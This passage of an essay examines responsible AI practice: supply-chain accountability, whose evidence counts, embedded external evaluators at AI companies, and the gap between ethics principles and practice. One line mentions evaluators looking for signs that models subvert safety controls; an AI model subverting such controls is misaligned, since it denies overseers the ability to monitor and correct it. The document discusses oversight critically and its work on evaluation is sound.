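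These people were partly right, because a client usually knows its own customers better than the author of a general framework does and can do more to protect them. But the client may not know that a risk exists. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers do not realise they have created a risk, or the risk appears only when several firms' parts work together. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every firm can plausibly blame another.

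The division of labour also determined who filled in ethics forms. A user experience researcher thought someone who talked to customers might complete an ethics assessment better than an engineer, but said "it was not my role". Another team assigned its first model card to a contractor.

Some interviewees saw harm more clearly when they stepped outside their usual tasks. One had trouble answering acquaintances who associated AI with drone killings. Another watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the software would record a worker's break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. The interviews are people's own accounts and cannot show how much harm the division of labour causes, but they suggest that what engineers notice depends heavily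 on what they can see from their jobs.

Widder and Nafus propose three ways forward, which differ in how much of the modular system they would keep.

| Proposal | What would change | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work within the modules | Each firm adds what it knows to a model card that travels with the model | It is easy to introduce, since people keep their present jobs | Affected people stay outside, and harms that fit no module are left to lawmakers |
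| Strengthen the links between firms | Customers question suppliers about their data and labour, and contracts support this | Information flows in both directions | It makes harmful uses harder but does not prevent them |
| Reject modularity | Developers build a system with the people it will affect | They are more likely to notice harm early | It is slow, and investors will object that it does not scale |

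For the second proposal, they describe a team that removed parts of its software to make it harder to turn face detection into face recognition. Others could still train a recognition system themselves, but it took more work. For the third, they describe a North Carolina project that created a patient intake form with community health workers, meeting weekly for 19 months and then less often for another six. Few companies would spend that long on a form. Stronger links seem the most practical choice for the routing system because its three firms already have contracts with each other. The company could ask for error rates by first language before it signed.

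### Whose evidence counts

The company would still have to decide what to accept as evidence. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder drew on his interviews with 75 technologists to argue that ethics work gains authority when it looks like measurement. Many of the technologists saw ethics paperwork as a chore. One engineer disliked model cards because two people might answer the same question differently, so his team wrote software to produce as many of the answers as possible. He was not sure the task needed a person at all.

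A woman of colour on a virtual reality team tried to use her own experience as evidence. The device displayed her hands as white, and she asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that people with one hand could use. She worried that colleagues would dismiss her view as a quirk of her identity. She was told that nobody had asked for these features, and the hands were changed to grey.

Widder's explanation is that numbers seem independent of the people who produce them, while someone speaking from experience obviously has a position. But somebody also chose which number to calculate. The routing system's overall error rate looks neutral, although it reflects a decision not to separate customers by first language. A complaint from a second-language customer sent to the wrong department might have led the team to the problem, but it could not have shown how often this happened, so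 the team needed both kinds of evidence.

Widder sees a role for measurement. He calls for "humble technical practices", in which people present figures together with what the figures cannot show. He also praises Gender Shades, a study that measured how facial recognition performed by gender and skin type. Witnesses later cited the study before the US Congress.

The virtual reality case is weaker support for his argument than it first appears, because the woman had also cited published papers on the benefits of diversity, and these did not persuade her team either. The deciding factor seems to have been whether paying customers had asked for the change. Widder's two studies also do not fully confirm each other, since the same developer of a body-scanning product seems to appear in both.

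### When an honest account becomes an excuse

An engineer who says "I can speak only for my part" may be giving an honest account or avoiding blame, and the two can sound the same. The pipe maker was also speaking from his own position. The public also needs common standards, because a customer comparing products or a court deciding who pays can do little with a collection of personal accounts in different terms.

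Suchman's essay offers limited help here, because she distrusted universal languages. She cited her Xerox colleague Levy's finding that attempts to create common formats for exchanging documents had led to islands of customisation. She preferred partial translations between groups that understand each other imperfectly.

A defender could reply that an excuse covers only the speaker's own part, whereas a located account also includes what the next person needs to know. The three firms behind the routing system might give either.

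| Firm | Excuse | Located account |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the language model | "Our model is general, and customers decide how to use it." | "We tested it mainly on fluent English. Test it on learners' writing before you rely on it." |
| Firm that adapted it | "We used a leading model and met the specification." | "The specification did not mention language, and we did not ask about it." |
| Company that uses it | "We bought the system and did not build it." | "Our test file records first language, but we compared only age groups." |

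Others can check something in each located account, and nobody has to accept it just because the speaker is sincere. Haraway also rejected relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other.

A common standard could use such accounts by requiring every firm to state which groups it tested, what error rates it found and what it could not find out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the regulated user of the system remains primarily responsible. This takes firms' different positions into account without letting each firm define its own duties.

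The reply answers only part of the objection, because without a law, a standard or a contract, a firm that prefers the excuse can keep using it. Located accountability is therefore more useful to a conscientious designer than to someone who has to deal with an unwilling one.

### Reading documents and being there

An outsider also needs to know whether an account is true, and written records often cannot establish that. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Both companies say their concern is the safety of advanced AI, and neither presents this as an application of Suchman's ideas. But the arrangements offer a way to compare reading about a team's work with being present for it.

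METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw five passages missing from the public version of one report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR had also interviewed key employees. A reviewer who works this way has to know what to ask for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo evaluates AI systems itself and wants this kind of access, but its point is reasonable. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model being developed, follow decisions and talk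 to staff.

Anthropic announced METR's new access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic can require some redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

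| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with company equipment and workspace | Six people for four months (Apollo); a team on site for six weeks (Transluce) |
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | What the agreed scope covers: signs that models subvert safety controls (Apollo), or OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce) |
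| What they may publish | Their risk assessments | Their findings and, for Apollo, the conditions and limits of its work |
| What the company may refuse | Publication of non-public information | Access beyond the scope and publication of confidential information; it may also ask for delays |

The right to redact can matter a great deal. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust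 METR's judgement of it. Even with access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

An outsider with complete documents can learn a good deal without watching anyone work. In August, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version included a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Being present adds most where nobody wrote anything down, as when the routing team decided that comparing age groups was enough.

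OpenAI's assessors are less free to come across such things. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge. Staff may also be guarded with outsiders, since OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees, including Tomek Korbak, who was METR's contact for an earlier investigation.

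Wider access does not make an assessor independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays one of its other evaluators, Accenture, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported.

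Assessors who work closely with a company can also drift into detached intimacy. A newcomer to the routing team's office might hear the engineers settle on age groups and ask about language. After a year of working beside them, the same person might think age is the obvious choice too.

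## Whether there is a gap between principles and practice

An assessor who has come to see age as the obvious choice would probably conclude that the routing team had kept its company's promise to treat customers fairly. A second-language customer whose enquiry went to the wrong department might say the company had broken it. Writers on responsible AI often describe such cases as a gap between principles and practice, but no one can measure that gap without knowing what the promise required, and the assessor and the customer disagree about that.

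### The ordinary claim

On the usual account, an organisation settles its principles, its teams fail to live up to them, and better tools or training would narrow the gap. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) puts a lack of tools first in its list of five such gaps. Developers had plenty of software for testing fairness but little for explainability, security or privacy. Even the fairness software covered data and models but not the process of designing them, so on this view somebody should build the missing tools.

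Other writers gave more weight to organisations. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a paper by Daniel Schiff, Bogdana Rakova and others that blamed the gap on poor incentives, divided responsibility and the distance between academic disciplines, among other causes. Their explanation is broader, but it still assumes that principles exist before the work and that the work fails to meet them. This idea remains common. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, also describes a persistent gap.

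Some failures fit this description well. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the example of New York City, which published an AI action plan in October 2023. The plan committed the city to principles such as accountability, fairness and transparency, and created a post to oversee them. By early 2024, reports had revealed that a chatbot meant to guide small-business owners through regulations tended to give misleading advice. People can agree that this was a failure without agreeing on an exact definition of responsible AI.

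Rattay and colleagues call the gap "well-documented", and the literature is large. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, and that companies had made the work more routine and adopted more toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lacked training, organisational support, and tools suited to their products.

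Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three used contextual inquiry (questioning people as they work), and two ran controlled experiments. The studies therefore show what practitioners find difficult better than they show how far a team departs from a principle or whether a tool brings it closer. Complaints have persisted as tools have spread, which casts doubt on the view that tools will close the gap but doesn't refute it, because practice might have been worse without them.

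### Principles without a settled meaning

The idea that principles come first assumes that they have a definite meaning before anyone applies them. Mittelstadt (2019) gave an early reason to doubt this in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. The many published sets of AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and being just. Mittelstadt thought this agreement could "hide deep political and normative disagreement". For example, two companies can both endorse justice if neither has to specify what it would give up for it.

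Medicine's principles are no more detailed than AI ethics principles, so their wording cannot explain why they might work better. According to Mittelstadt, doctors have common aims, a duty to act in their patients' interests, a long professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and legal accountability when things go wrong. AI developers have much less of each. A doctor unsure what avoiding harm requires can look at how colleagues and courts have handled similar cases, but a product team may have only the principle's wording to guide it when deciding what fairness requires.

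The comparison with medicine supports the view that principles get their meaning from use, but it also limits that view. Although every instruction is incomplete, as Suchman argued, a new doctor does not have to work out the meaning of harm alone. Other people's earlier use can make a principle fairly definite before a particular team applies it. AI principles are unusually open to interpretation partly because the field is young, so they may become more definite as cases accumulate.

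For now, practitioners often have to manage without such a history. Bennett (2025) interviewed 23 AI practitioners and observed one at work in a company's AI laboratory for *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*. They used rules of thumb, intuition and creative problem-solving to deal with uncertainty about their materials and methods. Bennett proposes treating ambiguity as a chance for ethical reflection, whereas under the ordinary claim it is a fault to remove.

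Herzog and Blank, in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise attempts to close the gap with clear rules or with advice bought from ethics "experts". They think both turn ethics into another form of technical implementation. Their criticism is reasonable for a principle such as fairness, whose meaning a team needs to discuss, but less convincing for a known danger, which a company can require every team to test for.

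### Start-ups that changed their principles as they worked

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to the idea that tools must bridge a gap between principles and practices. The metaphor suggests that the two are separate, that work proceeds in a line from one to the other, and that neither changes. Ruster and Davis compared these assumptions with fieldwork in three start-ups that had or planned AI products and were actively working on both their principles and their practices. They found that principles and practices were integrated, with no fixed order between them, and that the organisations' values changed over time and with circumstances.

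Ruster's doctoral research shows how what an organisation is able to do can help to determine its principles. In *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster worked with five organisations to design new practices instead of only observing them. ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026) describes one of them, a start-up of three or four people that spent about 18 months deciding what to promise. It already had general values, but worried about making a commitment it would not know how to act on. The group used thought experiments to work out which pledges were plausible on a start-up's funding, and this helped to shape the company's principles.

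In another case, the principle came first, but its meaning became more specific through the work. A data science team adopted Ruster's "Dignity Lens", a framework of ideas about dignity, and added it to the team's wiki and project software to prompt reflection throughout development. One data scientist used its idea of recognising people's identity to think about how the next version could involve stakeholders more meaningfully. The team arrived at this by considering the principle together with a product it had already designed, since "respect dignity" did not itself specify this step.

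Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that principles and practices affect each other, drawing on Ruster and Davis and on a 2025 article by David Moats and Sonja Trifuljesko about tinkering with both. People clarify, dispute and reformulate their commitments when they deal with particular technologies, data and users. A shortage of data, for example, can change both what a developer can do and what they think responsible work involves.

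*Responsible AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from management theory. It argues that the tension between the value organisations get from AI and their responsibility for it needs continuing management, although organisations treat it as a trade-off with a best solution. If the tension does need continuing management, a company could never finish implementing its principles, however good its tools.

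The start-ups are a favourable setting for this argument. When four people write both the principles and the product, they can quickly revise one in light of the other. In a large company, senior managers may publish the principles years before an engineer receives a checklist based on them, and the engineer usually has no way to change them. The way such a company divides its work creates the separation that Ruster and Davis reject. As alternatives to the bridge, Ruster suggests a hive or a jazz duet, in which each player responds to the other. The duet describes a small team well, but not a company whose engineers cannot respond to the people who set the principles.

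These organisations also wanted to be responsible, and some had sought Ruster out. The research shows that principles and practices can develop together, but because Ruster helped to create the practices, it does not show how often this happens without a researcher's help. The small start-up could still have failed to keep its pledges, even though it wrote them with its own circumstances in mind. It was afraid of promising too much and delivering too little, and after choosing its pledges it had to find ways to keep them from day to day.

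### Fourteen accounts of anti-trafficking work

Do-Ngoc and Carmel studied anti-trafficking work because people in it are strongly committed to its purpose, so commercial pressure is a less likely reason for falling short of principles. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they held 14 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees, identified by letters, included people from law enforcement, companies, universities, charities and international organisations. They had designed, studied or governed systems ranging from early ideas to tools in wide use.

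Do-Ngoc and Carmel use the concept of institutional logics to explain why people with a shared purpose disagreed. These logics are the practices and symbols through which a community gives meaning to its work, and they make some ways of acting seem natural. People with an investigative logic look for evidence that could support a prosecution. Those with a protective logic put the safety of the exploited person first, and those with a compliance logic want to manage a company's risk. All of them may say they are committed to privacy, but an investigator tends to see a digital trace as a way to find a victim, while a support worker tends to see it as a way for an abuser to find that victim.

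Do-Ngoc and Carmel divide the path from a concern to a finished system into four moments, and people can move back and forth between them. The third, situated action, is narrower than Suchman's idea of the same name and covers only what people manage to do about a judgement they have already made.

| Moment | How a concern gets lost | What Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody in that line of work sees a problem | Involve other kinds of expertise, including affected people's, when defining the task |
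| Judgement | Another aim outweighs the concern, and nobody explains why | Record the choice, who made it and on what grounds |
| Situated action | People lack money or authority, or leave the matter to somebody else | Supply both, and settle who is responsible at each stage |
| Materialisation | The system includes only part of the concern, never goes into use, or lapses | Check what became of earlier decisions, and fund maintenance |

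Perception is the hardest moment to study, because people cannot report what they have not noticed. Interviewee A looked for trafficking by combining visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. When asked whether such indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race, A answered, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that A's investigative work had not given A a ready way to think about the problem. That is plausible, but A may also have been cautious about discussing a sensitive subject while being recorded.

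The best example of judgement comes from a research team that developed a tool for screening workers who may be suffering exploitation. The team considered collecting photographs to distinguish workers with similar names, and frontline staff supported the idea. After weighing the benefit against the danger to workers, the team decided that photographs carried "too much risk of harm" and left them out.

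The usual claim of a gap between principles and practice fits this case badly, because the team had received no rule about photographs that it could follow or ignore. The ethical question arose as a technical one about how to tell two people apart. There were probably ethical reasons both for and against using photographs, since confusing two workers could also harm them. Someone inspecting the finished tool would see no photographs, but could not tell that the team had considered and rejected them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend that developers document the alternatives they reject and why.

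In other projects, people reached a judgement but could not act on it. Interviewee D, an academic, was building a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea from shipping and administrative data. D thought that doing this responsibly would mean spending a long time with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it: "If I had the resources, I would embed myself". The fellowship that supported the work did not provide the money, contacts or mandate for this. D lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished.

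Do-Ngoc and Carmel count this as a concern that got lost. But although D lost the chance to build the tool responsibly, D did not release one without the involvement D thought it needed. An unfinished prototype may be better than a finished one that wrongly labels ships or crews.

Interviewee L, a software engineer who built tools for collecting and analysing online data, thought that ethics was the responsibility of a technology's "applicator", because the creator could not know how people would use it. Engineers elsewhere in the AI supply chain gave Widder and Nafus much the same reason. Yet L also wished, looking back, to have found a good customer who would keep the tools going after the project ended, and to have seen the work through in a way that fitted L's own morality. L still had ethical concerns about the work, but no longer had a role in the project that would allow L to act on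 them.

Some concerns did become part of a system. The designers of a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no user accounts, does not collect internet addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a quick-exit button. Other tools lapsed when staff left. The worker-screening tool survived its team's move to another institution because a partner organisation took responsibility for it. The team then adapted the tool's questions and languages for other countries. Each adaptation could strengthen or weaken the original commitments, so a concern needs attention even after it has become part of a system.

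Training would help mainly with perception. It would not have paid for D's fieldwork or kept a tool running after its developers left. The study therefore strongly challenges the idea that one kind of remedy will close the gap. It poses a weaker challenge to the idea that practice falls short, because calling a concern "lost" implies that it should have survived. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that the gap is more complex than a failure to implement principles, but they do not deny that such failures happen.

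The study relies on what people said about their work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch anyone develop or use a system, and they interviewed no survivors or exploited workers, so they cannot say whether leaving out the photographs protected anybody. Developers may also have described their decisions as more orderly than they were, which Suchman thought people usually did when recounting their actions. With only one or two people from each setting, it is hard to separate the influence of institution and personality. Interviewees E and K, for example, both worked on tools for investigators but took opposite views of privacy. Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute K's view partly to academic training, though K might have held it anyway.

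### Institutions that allow principles to fail

There is better evidence of a gap between principles and practice in larger companies. Ruster cites a 1999 study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies. Most had adopted ethics policies and codes, which cost little, but they differed greatly in how far they put them into practice. Ruster also cites a 2024 study of large global firms by Bughin, which found that extensive use of responsible AI practices "remains rare". These findings are compatible with Ruster's own finding that principles and practices were integrated in start-ups, because start-ups and large firms are very different organisations.

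Some of these failures have an institutional cause. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) ask how an outsider could tell whether a company's ethics office is merely symbolic. They define ethics washing as announcing a commitment without acting in line with it, so identifying it doesn't require proof of what managers intended. They argue that an ethics office is symbolic if it has no power over the rest of the organisation.

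Under a 1971 theory by Hickson and colleagues, a department has power when it handles uncertainty that matters to the organisation, when nobody else could easily replace it, and when its work is central. Work is central if it connects with the work of other departments and the organisation's main work would soon suffer if it stopped. An office that decides whether each product may launch could meet all three conditions, while one that publishes optional advice for teams would probably meet none.

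Their main example is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which the company announced on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that product teams could ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, following criticism of its membership. The case shows that a company can announce a body to uphold its principles without giving it any means of doing so. It doesn't show how Google would have treated the council's advice, because the council never did any work.

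Biddle and colleagues describe three ways a powerful ethics office could still serve ethics washing. It may have too few staff to cover a large company, enforce the rules only when convenient, or help managers conceal misconduct. They suggest asking about the office's budget and staff, who can dismiss its members, and whether it can refuse to approve a project and has ever done so. In their view, a company that advertises its ethics office should answer these questions, and its silence is a reason for suspicion, though not proof.

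They offer a philosophical argument and a list of questions but have tested neither on a sample of companies. Still, the answers to the questions depend little on interpretation. For example, whether an office has ever stopped a launch is more definite than whether its company is fair.

Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, also think that changing institutions should come before instilling principles in individual practitioners. They argue that this requires binding law, because law gives organisations a motive to act and helps give broad principles a definite meaning. The second reason accepts much of what critics of the gap say, since it treats the principles as unfinished. But Maclure and Morin-Martel want legislators to help complete them, whereas Ruster and Davis describe organisations working out their own commitments.

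These positions can be combined. Companies can choose whatever meaning suits them if they alone decide what their principles mean, but legal rules on their own will not cover questions that arise only in a particular product, such as whether to photograph workers with similar names. A law could require a company to examine the risks to affected people and record its decision, and leave the developers to find out what those risks are.

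### Whether a team can break a situated rule

If people always have to work out what a rule requires, a team accused of breaking one could reply that it had applied the rule to its own situation. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed the general puzzle that someone can interpret a rule so that any action agrees with it. He answered that following a rule does not always involve interpreting it. People learn from training and shared practice what counts as following the rule, and in ordinary cases they can see that somebody has gone against it.

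Suchman's account is compatible with this answer. Her argument that applying a procedure takes work does not imply that people always do the work well, or at all. The accounts clerk in her early study had to find a way to meet the payment procedure's requirements when documents were missing, but would still have broken the procedure by paying the bill without finding out whether the office owed the money.

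Biddle and colleagues imagine an office that enforces its rules only when convenient. The company requires an ethical review before it releases any AI system, but a team worried about a deadline releases one without a review, sincerely believing it is safe. Skipping the review is a clear breach, although people could argue about whether the review was necessary or how much blame the team deserves.

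Interviewees E and K, by contrast, disagree about how a principle applies. E developed tools for investigating online data and thought data protection law was about looking after the data E already held. E said that where exploitation was taking place, people "have no right to privacy". K accepted that linking personal data could help the police, but thought that identifying individuals put a system in "a completely different category" of risk. K thought human rights fully justified the resulting limits on investigations. Both could endorse a statement such as "we respect privacy", but we could not tell from its wording which of them had departed from it.

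One side in a dispute like this can still be wrong. COHUBICOL, a European research project on law and computing, explains that written legal rules are open to interpretation, so people can contest them. E and K can argue about the same text, and a court can decide what data protection law requires whether or not E agrees. The ruling will need interpreting too, but it settles their case, and people with similar cases will know more than E and K did. Companies seldom have anything like a court to rule on their principles, so disputes about them can continue until whoever controls the launch gets their way.

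K also wanted to change a principle. Agencies that assess vulnerability often give priority to women and children. K objected that "men can never have high vulnerability" under such a system and developed a different model, but few people adopted it. An official who ranks an exploited man low under the old classification is applying it correctly, so someone looking only for a gap between principle and practice would miss the fault, which is in the principle.

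The routing company could face all three situations. Suppose it has a rule that every team must compare error rates for relevant groups before launch.

| Situation | What happens | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear breach | A team launches without comparing any groups | The test records |
| Disputed application | A team compares age groups and says these are the relevant ones | A decision by someone with authority who has heard from customers |
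| Change of the principle | The company adds first language to the rule for every team | An announcement with reasons and a starting date |

A case can move from one row to another when a reviewer's interpretation makes the rule more definite. The words "relevant groups" did not clearly rule out the original team's choice of age. If a reviewer later decides that relevant groups include language groups for any system that reads customers' writing, the next team to leave them out will clearly breach the rule.

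Shared practice is a less reliable guide when everyone who shares it overlooks the same thing. If the team, the reviewer and the assessor all think of age first, none of them will see anything to dispute. The customer would, but has no part in the company's practice. Do-Ngoc and Carmel propose "epistemic infrastructure", meaning lasting arrangements through which the knowledge of affected people can reach developers and influence their decisions. The routing company could do this simply by sending complaints about misdirected enquiries to the reviewer as well as to customer service.

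A company may also present a breach of a rule as an interpretation of it or a change to it. Suppose a team launches a system without the required review, and its managers then say the rule was only ever meant for major systems. This claim can be checked against earlier cases. If the company used to hold back equally small systems until they passed review, its teams understood the rule to cover them, and this team broke it. The managers may still have good reasons to exempt small systems in future, but a later exemption cannot excuse this launch.
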